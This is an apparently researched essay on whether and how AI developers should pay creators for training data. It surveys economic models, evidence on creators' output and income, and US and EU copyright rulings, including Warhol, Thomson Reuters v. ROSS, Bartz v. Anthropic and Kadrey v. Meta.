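The harm to creators in Gans's model comes from leakage, the chance that someone can get a particular work out of the AI product instead of buying it. If *L* is the average share of demand that creators expect to lose this way, a creator makes content of quality

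*x* = ¼(1 − *L*).

With a ban on training, *L* is zero and quality is 0.25. If training is free and creators expect to lose 20%, quality falls to 0.20. But free training also makes it cheaper to build good AI, by an amount that depends on *γ*, the measure of how much works help the developer. Free training brings the larger total benefit if

*γ* > *L*² / 2(1 − *L*).

If creators expect to lose 20%, *γ* has to exceed 0.025. That threshold rises to 0.25 for an expected loss of 50% and to 1.6 for a loss of 80%.

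Most of these thresholds are easy to pass. At a 50% loss, free training is the better policy even if the works reduce the developer's costs by little more than 3%. One reason is that Gans counts it as a gain when people who would never have bought a work get it through AI. Another is that AI in this model harms creators only by reproducing their works. The model assumes that a new AI-made thriller takes no sales from a human one, so the result leaves out the competition many writers fear most.

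The best rule in Gans's model lets developers train on everything and makes them compensate creators afterwards for lost profits. If an author loses $10,000 because people read her book through a chatbot, the developer pays her $10,000, so she has as much reason to write as she would under full copyright. The developer must earn enough to pay these damages, and somebody has to work out what each author lost, which Gans acknowledges could be expensive.

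In other work, Gans finds that copyright can be desirable when the two sides can negotiate before training. This suggests that a permission rule makes more sense for a newspaper's archive than for a million personal blogs.

### Paying for new works

Peukert is less concerned with leaked copies than with AI going out of date. In this model, the value of AI to its users is proportional to

*σ<sup>g</sup>* · *S* · *μ<sup>m</sup>*.

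Here *S* is the stock of existing works and *σ* is the share of them that developers may use. The freshness of the data, *μ*, is 1 if new works appear as fast as old ones lose their usefulness, and less than 1 if they appear more slowly. The exponents *g* and *m* measure how much missing and outdated works matter. For example, if new works appear at 80% of the rate needed to keep the data fresh and *m* is 0.5, AI is worth about 11% less than it would be at the full rate.

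Peukert used this model to compare four policies, with numbers taken from economic studies where possible.

| Policy | What developers may use | Payment to creators | Total benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | Every work | A royalty set by a public authority | $98.8 billion |
| Licensing market (opt-in) | Works whose owners agree | A negotiated royalty | $84.6 billion |
| Exception | Every work | None | $79.8 billion |
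| Exception with opt-out | Every work whose owner hasn't objected | None | $73.9 billion |

The statutory licence ranks first because it keeps every work available for training and raises enough money for new ones, while the opt-out ranks last because it removes works without funding new ones.

However, creators gain almost nothing from the statutory licence. They receive about $2.2 billion and spend nearly all of it on making additional works, which leaves them with $3 million. In the licensing market they keep $32.2 billion, but consumers' benefit falls from $96.7 billion to $54.9 billion. Peukert reasons that once a royalty pays for enough new works, a higher one mainly makes AI more expensive. That follows from the incentive theory, but someone who thinks creators deserve a share of what their work earns would have no reason to limit the royalty to that level.

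Peukert warns that the figures only illustrate the model and are not policy advice. They also leave out the pleasure people get from reading books or looking at pictures directly, because the model's consumers are AI users. If payment leads to more works, counting that pleasure would strengthen the case for paying creators.

The need for fresh data also differs between kinds of work. Peukert notes that news loses its usefulness quickly and literature much more slowly. A chatbot needs new reporting to answer questions about yesterday's election, but it can probably learn to write dialogue from thirty-year-old novels. Keeping AI up to date is therefore a better reason to pay reporters than to pay novelists.

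### When a powerful developer sets the price

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) argues that creators would make too little effort under both free training and full property rights. In its model, creators work only for what an AI developer pays them, so they make no effort if training is free. That assumption exaggerates the problem for novelists, who also sell books to readers.

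Full property rights force the developer to pay, but a single large buyer can keep the price down. Suppose each hour a writer spends on a text makes the AI model worth $100 more. Her first hour costs her $10 because she could have spent it on something else, her second costs $20, and so on. She should work ten hours, since the tenth costs $100 and adds $100. But to get ten hours at one hourly rate, the developer would have to pay $100 for each of them, and it would make no profit. It does best by offering $50 an hour and getting five hours.

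Dai and colleagues find that this reduction to half applies to the most original creators, whose work overlaps least with anyone else's. In a large crowd of creators with similar work, effort falls only to about 79% of the best level. More effort from any of them adds little, because the others have already supplied much the same thing. The value of extra effort there falls roughly with the square of effort, *h*, so the best level satisfies

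1/*h*² = *kh*,

where *k* reflects the cost of effort. The developer behaves as if this cost were twice as high, because a better rate for the last hour also applies to all the earlier ones. It therefore chooses *h* so that

1/*h*² = 2*kh*.

This halves *h*³ and reduces *h* to about 79% of its previous value. Dai and colleagues call the difference between 50% and 79% an "originality penalty".

They propose an organisation that would bargain for many creators at once and pay more to those whose work is original. But they assume the organisation knows how much each creator contributes, which nobody can yet measure cheaply. Competition between developers should also make the problem smaller than it is in a model with one buyer.

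People who don't create for money may respond differently. *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* models people who contribute to a shared resource. In the model, when AI adds similar contributions, people have more reason to supply ones that take more effort, and overall quality rises. Dai and colleagues cite studies showing that traffic to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell significantly after ChatGPT appeared. This doesn't quite refute the model, since people might be asking ChatGPT the easy questions and saving the hard ones for the site.

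### What artists did

In *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, a report for the U.S. Copyright Office, Gans, Greenstein and colleagues (2025) set out what researchers would need to measure. The most important unknown is how often training replaces a use that would have earned a creator money. They expect this to happen only some of the time, as with piracy, where studies found less than one lost sale for each unauthorised copy.

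They also point out that creators may react even if they lose no sales. Some want credit for their work or control over its use, and unpaid training could discourage them from making new works. Others may put their work behind a paywall to make developers negotiate, which would also shut out human readers who don't pay.

Some of the best evidence comes from websites where people share or sell pictures. Peukert reviews four studies, three of which estimate that new work fell by about 20%, but the studies examine different changes.

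| Website | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unsplash | It released photographs for commercial AI use | Uploads fell by roughly 20% |
| DeviantArt | It launched an image generator and included artists' work in AI training by default | Digital artists who didn't use AI published 21% fewer works |
| A stock photo site | It began accepting AI-made images | The number of other images fell by about 20% |

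The Unsplash study comes closest to measuring the effect of training alone. In the summer of 2020, Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 images, and the researchers compared photographers whose pictures were included with those whose pictures were not. Photographers in the dataset left the site at a higher rate than usual and uploaded less, and professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs. Image generators were not yet serious competitors for photographers, so lost sales are an unlikely explanation. But Peukert, who also worked on that study, acknowledges that none of the four studies can show whether people reacted for economic reasons.

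DeviantArt artists who also posted on Instagram kept posting to Instagram as before, so they seem to have withheld pictures from DeviantArt rather than made fewer. The fourth study in Peukert's review also suggests that contributions moved between sites. When one site introduced generative AI, its users contributed less, while a rival site that banned AI received more. So a 20% fall in uploads on one site may mean a much smaller fall in the number of new works, or none. The public can still lose something if artists move their pictures to places where fewer people can see them.

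The stock photo site's photographers would have faced the same new competitors even if the developers had paid for every training image, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of a training fee.

Competition also seems to explain much of the drop in illustrators' uploads to Pixiv, a site for anime and manga artwork. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied artists there who did not adopt AI as their main tool. Illustrators uploaded significantly less after the launch of a prominent image generator. Comic artists, whose pictures have to match closely from panel to panel, were less affected. Viewers also bookmarked fewer illustrations. Uploads fell most among illustrators of the characters that AI users depicted most often, such as Pokémon. Objections to unpaid training alone would not easily explain why these illustrators cut back more than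 others.

### Books and earnings

The number of new e-books Amazon received rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 a month by late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) finds that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI-written text. People used these books less, and average quality fell.

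Authors who were already publishing before AI writing tools spread went on to release more books, while the number they released without AI text stayed stable. This is some evidence against a large drop in human writing. However, a novel that took three years to write and came out in 2025 may reflect a decision made before ChatGPT. People who gave up on becoming writers also wouldn't appear among these established authors.

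Readers seem to have gained a little from the additional books. An earlier version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, put the gain at 7% of consumer surplus, the difference between what books are worth to readers and what they pay. The later version describes the gain only as modest.

People buy AI-written books. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) matched the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels with daily sales records from Amazon. Books with more than 25% AI text made up a larger share of the catalogue than of sales, but they sold on a commercial scale, and none disclosed whether it contained AI writing. Some of those sales may have replaced sales of books by human authors, while others may have been to readers who would not have bought another book instead.

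Surveys in Japan suggest that some creators have lost income to generative AI. In a survey by the newspaper Nikkei in March and April 2026, 22% of about 300 illustrators, designers and other visual artists said that generative AI had reduced their income over the past year, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*. The most common reason was fewer orders from companies. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* describes another survey, in which about 12% of creative workers reported a loss, including 2.7% who had lost more than half their income. Some said clients had demanded lower fees or replaced them with AI.

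These figures rely on people's own judgement of why they earned less. They also concern lost commissions, which a training fee would replace only in part. If an illustrator's annual income falls from $30,000 to $15,000, even an annual fee of $1,000 would replace only one-fifteenth of the loss.

The evidence on news is mixed. Peukert cites an early study in which overall traffic to American news sites remained stable relative to traffic in the EU after Google introduced AI summaries in the US but not yet in the EU. Dai and colleagues cite a later field experiment in which the summaries drew visitors away from publishers. If a publisher loses advertising income because a search engine summarises today's articles, paying it for training on last year's articles would not remove the cause of that loss.

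### What it costs to ask permission

Requiring payment could also do harm if it led to worse AI models. In an earlier example, ten million equally useful books together added $1 billion to the value of a model, or $100 each. Suppose it costs a developer $400 to find the owner of a book and agree on terms. The developer won't license any of the books, even if every author would accept $50. Under a rule that requires permission, the authors earn nothing and the public loses the $1 billion of value.

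The $400 figure is plausible. Peukert cites an estimate that clearing the rights to older works can cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitising them. For a book that costs $20 to scan, that would be $400 to $1,000. About 13% of European books still in copyright are orphan works, whose owners nobody can identify or find. For newspapers from the early twentieth century, the share can reach 95%. Songs have become harder to license too, because the number of songwriters and publishers per track has tripled in sixty years.

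Sometimes the lack of a deal does no harm. If an author wants at least $300 for a book that is worth $100 to the developer, Gans and colleagues would call it efficient for the developer to do without the book. The public loses out when both sides could agree on a price but finding each other costs too much.

ICLE, a law and economics research centre, concludes from these costs that the law should restrict training less. In comments to the UK's Intellectual Property Office, it also predicts that if developers needed permission, they would deal mainly with large copyright owners and train their models less on independent creators' work. In return for freer training, ICLE would give creators stronger rights against AI output that closely resembles their work.

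That exchange would help an author whose book a chatbot reproduces, but not the thriller writer who loses 1,500 sales to AI-made books that copy none of her sentences. A training fee would not have solved her problem either.

Collective licensing could make permission much cheaper. If an organisation represented all ten million authors and spent $5 per book on administration, up to $95 per book would remain for them. Music already has such organisations. But ICLE points out that many people who write online don't belong to one, and that a single pool of rights could act as a monopoly. Dai and colleagues see the pool's bargaining power as an advantage, because it would offset the power of a large developer.

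Under an opt-out rule, developers may use any work whose owner has not objected, so they do not have to find millions of owners. Gans and colleagues think this would still require a central register and some way for owners to check that developers had removed their works. Peukert reports that existing opt-outs cover a very large number of works but come mostly from a few owners, such as stock photography sites. The remaining data may therefore be a poor sample of what people create.

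Studies give some idea of how much developers lose without copyrighted works. Peukert cites Jia and Nagaraj, who found that language models answered questions about copyrighted books better if those books had been in their training data. One collection of public domain images has 12.4 million captioned pictures, while a comparable collection from the open web has 5 billion. Countries whose copyright law allows text and data mining have had about 0.5% faster growth in research output, patents and new companies, although they may also differ in other ways.

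However, each additional work improves a model less than the one before. Peukert also describes research in which most of 310 models, each trained further on a small, specialised dataset, beat GPT-4 on many tasks. A developer that can afford only the most useful works may therefore lose a smaller share of its model's performance than of its training works.

Gans and colleagues suggest removing one kind of data at a time, such as the Times archive or a collection of restaurant reviews, and measuring how much worse the model becomes. Testing one archive this way would take one extra training run, instead of the ten million needed to value every book separately.

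## Whether either side's costs count in the law on training

Economists want to know how payment for training affects the supply of new works. American judges decide only whether a particular developer broke the law, mostly by weighing the four fair use factors. The factors don't mention costs, but judges have considered some, mainly the price a developer avoided paying and the very low cost of its model's output. They have given much less weight to the years a novelist spent writing and the billions a developer spent on chips.

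### Transformative use since *Warhol*

In 1981 the photographer Lynn Goldsmith took a portrait of the musician Prince. Three years later she licensed it to *Vanity Fair* for $400, so that an artist could use it once as the reference for an illustration. The artist, Andy Warhol, also made fifteen other pictures from it without her knowledge. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's owner, Condé Nast, paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to print one of them, an orange portrait, on a cover, and Goldsmith received nothing.

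In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered only the first fair use factor, and only that $10,000 licence. Seven of the nine justices sided with Goldsmith, holding that adding new expression or meaning does not by itself make a use transformative. Judges must ask how far the purpose or character of the use differs from the original's, and weigh that difference against the commercial nature of the use. Here the photograph and the orange portrait served much the same purpose, which was to illustrate a magazine story about Prince. When the purposes are that close, the copier needs some other justification, such as having to quote a song in order to parody it.

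Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, thought the majority had ignored how much Warhol changed the photograph. The majority answered that copyright owners also control adaptations, which change the original too. If any substantial change were enough, that right would mean very little. The same reasoning applies to a developer who argues that it built a new product at great expense. However much it spent, it still needs a different purpose or a good reason for copying.

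The majority also repeated a point from *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, a 1994 case about a rap parody. Someone who copies a work without commenting on it may be doing so "to avoid the drudgery in working up something fresh", which weakens a claim of fair use. The effort the copier saved therefore counts against the copier.

Whether training serves a different purpose from the works it uses depends a lot on how broadly a judge describes the purpose. A judge could say that novels entertain readers while ChatGPT helps people with tasks, which puts the purposes far apart, or that both supply prose for people to read, which makes them overlap. A more specific description probably helps, but it gives different answers for different works. People who ask a chatbot about yesterday's election are using it much as they would use a newspaper, while hardly anyone uses a chatbot in place of a particular sonnet.

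### *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training found the purposes very close. The case involved ROSS Intelligence, a small legal search company founded by three computer science students at the University of Toronto. They wanted to let lawyers type a question in plain English and get back the relevant passages from judges' opinions, which are not under copyright.

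Their main rival was Westlaw, the research service of Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in an opinion, and link each one to the passage it comes from. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes how ROSS used them:

1. ROSS hired a company called LegalEase to produce about 25,000 memos. Each memo posed a legal question and offered four to six passages from opinions in reply.
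2. The memo writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions.
3. They labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant. The great ones were most often the passages that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
4. ROSS converted the memos into a form that software could read, and trained its system to recognise which passages answer a question well.

The finished system searched about ten million opinions and returned extracts from them. It generated no text, so ROSS's customers never saw a headnote. But ROSS hoped to replace Westlaw. It compared itself with Westlaw in advertisements and charged similar prices, and some law firms switched. ROSS closed its platform in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*).

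ROSS's own expert found that the memo questions closely resembled 2,830 headnotes but differed significantly from the opinions. Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals court judge sitting in the federal district court in Delaware for this case, reviewed those headnotes and found that any reasonable juror would have to conclude ROSS's contractors had copied 2,243 of them. In February 2025, he revised his 2023 ruling and held that ROSS had infringed the copyright in those 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair. The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, agreed on 29 September 2026.

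Thomson Reuters has some 28 million headnotes, which must have taken enormous work to write. Under *Feist*, that work did not entitle the company to copyright. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, relied instead on the editors' choices about which point of law to cover, which facts to include and how to state the point accurately in a few words. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), she found in these choices the minimal "creative spark" that copyright requires. The court left open whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words exactly would qualify, since none of the 2,243 headnotes at issue did.

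Authors Alliance, a group for authors who want their work to reach many readers, complains in the full title of *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court "Gets Merger Wrong and Does a Disservice to Fair Use". Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not cover an expression if there are only a few ways to express the idea. Suppose a court decides that landlords must return a tenant's deposit within thirty days. An accurate one-sentence summary can hardly avoid repeating those words, so a copyright on the summary would come close to a copyright on the rule itself.

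This is a strong objection to protecting the shortest headnotes. It is weaker for longer ones, where an editor selects facts from a complicated case and two good editors might write quite different summaries. Ignoring the editors' labour makes the question harder to avoid, because most of the skill in a headnote goes into getting the law right, and copyright doesn't protect the law.

ROSS argued that its purpose differed from Westlaw's because Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, while ROSS used them only inside a training process. The court accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference. But Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a tool that does the same. The court called ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best".

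ROSS also relied on cases in which companies had to copy a competitor's software to reach parts that copyright does not protect. ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free opinions, but found the headnotes quicker. The court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Brinsa thinks companies should take that line seriously if their data strategy relies on convenience.

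Suppose a memo writer earns $30 an hour and needs twelve minutes to write a question from an opinion, but only two to adapt one from a headnote. Over 25,000 memos, the headnotes save $125,000. Under the court's reasoning, ROSS could not justify copying by pointing to that saving, and the same would be true if the saving were $500. The amount Thomson Reuters spent on the headnotes would not change the calculation either, because ROSS's writers would have saved the same ten minutes however long an editor took over each one.

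Judges in other cases have been more willing to accept copying that saves effort. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), a California-based appeals court let a company copy the PlayStation's built-in software repeatedly while working out how to imitate the console. Sony objected that the engineers could have made fewer copies by working differently. The court replied that requiring fewer copies would often force engineers to use the less efficient method and waste their effort. But Connectix had to copy Sony's software whichever method it chose, whereas ROSS had a source it could use without copying anyone's protected work.

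Developers of language models will say that they resemble Connectix, because nobody can learn how modern prose works without a great deal of it, and most of it is under copyright. That need may well explain why they copied, but not why they copied without paying where an owner was offering a licence.

Among the other factors, the nature of the headnotes slightly favoured ROSS because they were published and mostly factual. ROSS pointed out that it had taken well under 1% of Westlaw's collection, but the court treated each headnote as a complete work and thought ROSS had not needed any of them. The market harm was clear because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw.

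Neither side can rely too heavily on the decision in disputes about chatbots. Authors Alliance's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), written after the trial court's ruling, pointed out that the facts differed significantly from those in most AI lawsuits. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the appeals court stressed this was not a generative AI case, but that lawyers expect others to test its reasoning almost immediately. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, takes the copyright owners' view that the decision is bad news for developers. The strongest support for that view is that the court considered what the training was for instead of treating training as a separate purpose.

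### Why two judges found language models different

Two federal judges in San Francisco had already ruled on language models in June 2025, two days apart. Both thought training was highly transformative.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the books used to train Claude. Judge William Alsup compared the model to a reader who wants to become a writer and learns from books in order to write something different. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, and Alsup noted that the case would have been different if Claude had done so.

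In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria reasoned that people read books for entertainment or education, while Llama is a tool for jobs such as editing an email, translating a passage or writing a skit. Even when the plaintiffs' experts tried to make Llama reproduce the books, it output no more than fifty words from any of them.

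Neither judge gave Anthropic or Meta credit for the money it spent on training. The judges' reasoning would also apply to a student who trained a small model for $100, as long as people used it for similarly varied tasks. ROSS also spent money turning headnotes into a different kind of product, but its customers used it for the same job as the headnotes.

| | *ROSS* | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|---|
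| Works at issue | 2,243 headnotes | Millions of books | Books by thirteen authors |
| What the system does | Finds passages in court opinions | Generates text | Generates text |
| Difference in purpose | Minimal | Very large | Very large |
| Where the copies came from | Westlaw, through contractors | Pirate libraries and purchased books | Pirate libraries |
| Effect on the market | A direct substitute | No harm of a relevant kind | Dilution could count, but the authors lacked evidence |
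| Result | Not fair use | Training fair, keeping a pirated library not | Fair use on this evidence |

### The price of a copy

Judges have considered whether developers bought the books, though they have ignored the cost of training. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. It later spent many millions of dollars on printed books, which it cut from their bindings, scanned and threw away. Alsup held that the scanning was fair use because Anthropic had bought each book and replaced the printed copy with a single digital one. But he refused to excuse the pirated library, which Anthropic meant to keep for general use whether or not it trained on every book. He noted that Anthropic could have bought the books but had wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog".

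That comes close to the problem in ROSS, where copying made the developer's work easier. In both cases the developer had another way to get what it needed and chose the cheaper one.

Chhabria, by contrast, thought that Meta's downloading of pirated copies had to be judged together with its purpose, which was to train a highly transformative model. The source of the copies was still relevant, for example if downloading them helped the pirate sites, but it did not by itself decide whether the use was fair. Meta won despite using pirated copies, so the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) overstated the law when it called lawful sourcing "a threshold requirement" for fair use after *Bartz*, though it is good advice for developers.

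The Third Circuit was unsure how much good faith still matters in fair use, but said that to whatever extent it does, ROSS's conduct also counted against it. ROSS had tried to use the login of a law firm that had invested in it, after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. One of its employees had also posed as a lawyer in solo practice when asking about an account.

The price that matters in *Bartz* is unrelated to what a book cost to write. If Anthropic buys a second-hand novel for $12, it has done what Alsup required, but the novelist who spent three years on it receives nothing, since authors do not earn royalties on used books. Paying for copies therefore answers the complaint that a developer stole books, but does very little about the complaint that it benefited from expensive work for free.

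### The kind of work, and how much a developer copies

The second fair use factor can work against creators whose costs were high. Judges give more protection to creative works than to factual ones, so under this factor it is easier to justify copying a newspaper investigation that cost $200,000 than a poem that cost nothing to write.

In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court gave weight to an investment made by programmers who were not parties to the case. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from Java so that programmers could use commands they already knew when they wrote software for Android. The Court noted that much of the value of those lines came from the time programmers had spent learning the commands. If Oracle could stop Google from using the commands, it would profit from that effort and make it harder for those programmers to create new software. The Court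 found the copying fair.

This reasoning does not fit AI training well, though a developer could try to use it by citing the hours its customers have spent learning to work with ChatGPT. Programmers had learned the very lines that Google copied, but ChatGPT's customers have not learned to use any particular novel in its training data.

Under the third fair use factor, judges ask how much someone copied and how important that part was to the work. Language models train on whole books, but Alsup and Chhabria both thought this reasonable given what training requires. The effort a creator put into a part is a poor guide to its importance. A novelist may spend a year on a chapter that readers skip and write the most memorable page in an afternoon.

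### Lost sales, licence fees and dilution

Under the fourth factor, harm to the market, judges measure what a writer loses rather than what she spent, even though this is where her costs seem most likely to matter. In the earlier example, a thriller writer lost 1,500 sales at $10 each to competition from AI. Her loss is $15,000 whether she spent $40,000 on the book or wrote it in a weekend.

A developer can reduce a writer's income in three ways: its model may reproduce the writer's book, the developer may decline to pay for a training licence, or the model may flood the market with competing books. Judges agree that reproduction can count, but they disagree about the other two.

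Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count the licence fees that the authors might have charged for training. Chhabria explained that counting them would be circular, because an author loses a fee only if the developer needed her permission, and the court has to decide whether it did.

Courts in New York may answer differently. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), scientists at an oil company photocopied journal articles for their files. The New York appeals court counted the lost licence fees because publishers had already created a workable way to pay for photocopies. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, relies on that case in a brief against OpenAI and lists recent deals to show that a market for training licences exists. Under this approach, each licence one developer buys makes it harder for another to argue that paying was impossible.

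The argument from licences is still somewhat circular, since developers sign some of them to avoid being sued. This objection is weaker where developers also pay for something besides permission, such as quick access to a well-organised archive, but a court would then have to work out how much of the fee was for permission.

**Dilution.** Chhabria thought the most promising argument against developers was that their models could flood the market with competing works, even if none of those works copied the originals. A model can help one person produce endless romances or spy novels in a tiny fraction of the time it used to take. He thought this could undermine the incentive to write, especially for authors who are not yet famous, and he expected it to make unlicensed training illegal in many cases.

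The relevant cost in this argument is that of producing the competing books. If a model needed three years and $40,000 to produce each thriller, it could not flood the market, however many thrillers it had trained on. Developers have spent heavily to make writing cheap, and under Chhabria's reasoning that low cost may make their training unlawful.

Alsup disagreed. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schoolchildren who learn to write well will produce competing books, and said that copyright law does not protect authors from such competition. Chhabria called the comparison inapt, because teaching children does not give one person the means to produce countless competing books.

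Chhabria is surely right about the scale. But the fourth factor concerns harm to the value of a copyrighted work, and copyright has never given a thriller writer any right over the genre. The judges disagree about whether making copies during training turns ordinary competition into a harm the law recognises.

The U.S. Copyright Office took Chhabria's side in a May 2025 report, a month before he ruled. The report concluded that training on large and varied collections will often be transformative, but that how a developer later uses the model also matters. The Office thought the speed and scale of AI output could seriously dilute markets, and it was willing to count lost licence fees where a market exists or is likely to develop. It also concluded that some commercial training would go beyond fair use, particularly when a developer uses pirated copies to produce works that compete with the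 originals. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* reports that the Office considers fair use highly dependent on the facts. The Office recommended leaving licensing to the market for now. It issued the report as a pre-publication version, and courts do not have to follow it.

The Department of Justice took the opposite position on dilution in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the OpenAI litigation. It called Chhabria's treatment of the fourth factor "deeply flawed", in a passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026). The department cited Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. If competition after copying were enough to defeat fair use, it argued, Didion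 would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published.

Didion's typing tests the principle well, but it doesn't show how large the effect could be, because one more novelist, even a very good one, takes few sales from Hemingway. Under *Campbell*, judges must also consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. This partly answers developers who say that no single book matters to a model. When assessing market harm, a judge can consider the effect of many developers training on many books, without isolating one novel's contribution.

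Even so, authors need evidence. In *Kadrey*, Meta's expert analysed book sales and found no sign that Llama had reduced them, while the authors offered almost no evidence of dilution. Chhabria therefore ruled for Meta, though he stressed that his decision covered only those thirteen authors. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, writes that, in Chhabria's view, training is usually unfair but these authors lost because of poor lawyering. Chhabria's remark that training is usually unfair did not affect the outcome, so other judges need not follow it.

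### Whether payment would stop AI development

Developers also sometimes tell courts that if they had to pay for training data, they could not build the models at all, and the public would lose the benefits. ROSS made a version of this argument and lost.

Chhabria called the idea that rulings against developers would stop the technology "ridiculous". He wrote that companies expect to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from these products, and that if they need copyrighted works as much as they say, they will find a way to pay for them. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences before it turned to pirate libraries.

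This is a good answer to the claim that developers cannot afford to pay. It does not show that they ought to, since even a rich company owes nothing for using a fact. It also overlooks the cost of finding owners and agreeing on terms, which can exceed what a book is worth to a developer. A related problem is scale, which the law professor Sag thinks the Justice Department could have explained better. Licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does in music, but Sag does not think it can work for billions. Existing deals cover valuable collections such as Reddit, but only a tiny part of the material needed to train the largest models.

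The department made a different argument about cost, that only the largest technology companies could afford broad licensing and that compulsory licensing would then act mainly as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". Both claims may be true, but they concern which policy is best for the country. Sag, who agrees with most of the statement, would be surprised if a court cited them as the reason for its interpretation of the Copyright Act, though they might influence a judge without being mentioned.

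### What developers pay when they lose

After the *Bartz* ruling, Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated library. In September 2025, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 500,000 books, or roughly $3,000 each, and to destroy the pirated files. The court gave preliminary approval that month, and Contreras listed the case as settled in July 2026. The money compensates owners for the pirated copies and doesn't license training. Alsup's ruling that training itself was fair never reached an appeals court.

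The sum per book reflects what Anthropic might have lost at trial. American law lets many copyright owners claim statutory damages, which do not require proof of a loss. They range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 500,000 books, the total would be between $375 million and $75 billion. The settlement was four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum.

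Under the settlement, a book that took a week to write qualified for the same $3,000 as one that took ten years. To be included, a book needed a timely registration with the U.S. Copyright Office, so a novelist who had spent three years on a book and never registered it got nothing. This requirement is one reason why seven million downloaded copies led to payment for only about half a million works.

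When judges set statutory damages themselves, one cost they should consider is the expense the infringer saved. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), the appeals court in New York listed this among the factors, along with the infringer's profits and the revenue the owner lost. For a pirated book, the expense saved might be its $12 price or a $5,000 licence. The list does not include the three years the author spent writing the book.

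A developer's investment could also matter if an owner asks a court to order the destruction of a model. Before granting such an order, American judges compare the hardship to each side and consider the public interest, so a developer could argue that destroying a model that cost $2 billion would be out of proportion to the harm. As in *Sheldon*, the developer would be using its spending to reduce the remedy after losing on liability. One problem with this argument is that it would make a developer harder to stop if it spent more before anyone sued.

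### The OpenAI cases in New York

The next important American ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein, who is handling the combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. The plaintiffs include newspapers, book authors and publishers. Both OpenAI and the writers have asked Stein to decide important questions without a trial, and the Copyright Alliance filed a brief against OpenAI's request in October 2026. Neither *ROSS* nor the two California decisions bind him.

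The Justice Department's statement of 1 September, which is only advisory, appears to be the US government's first position in these lawsuits, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The department wants Judge Stein to assess training separately from what the model later produces. It relies on *Warhol*, where the Supreme Court considered one licence and said nothing about Warhol's other uses of the photograph. On this view, if a chatbot reproduces an article, the newspaper can sue over that answer, but the training remains fair.

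Sag thinks this is mostly right but too absolute. Suppose a developer trains a model only on the Harry Potter novels, and the model reliably produces stories that closely follow their characters and plots. It would be artificial to ignore those stories when asking why the developer copied the books. Sag would keep the two questions separate but let a developer's handling of the output affect the answer on training.

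The Copyright Alliance argues that training has no transformative purpose, and that *Warhol* has weakened many of the earlier cases OpenAI cites. It also wants courts to weigh the knowing use of pirated copies heavily against fair use. That would help the writers who accuse OpenAI of downloading their books from LibGen, but it would help a newspaper much less if OpenAI collected its articles from the open web.

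The Times's "massive investment" in journalism could help its case indirectly, because it might show that reporting depends on income from readers and licences and that losing this income would reduce it. But the Times would still have to prove that OpenAI's use threatens that income. A newspaper that spent half as much on staff but lost the same number of subscriptions would have just as good a case under the fourth factor.

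### Law outside the United States

In the European Union, legislation covers much of what American judges decide through fair use. A 2019 directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, which means analysing works with software to find patterns. The first lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and owners cannot refuse. The second lets anyone else, including a commercial developer, copy lawfully accessible works unless the owner has opted out. For works online, the opt-out must be machine-readable.

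These exceptions do not compensate owners for the cost of making a work or for its use. A developer pays nothing for a work unless its owner has objected, in which case the owner can charge whatever a developer will pay. The exceptions also apply to the EU's database right, so even a right that depends on investment does not prevent training if its owner has not opted out.

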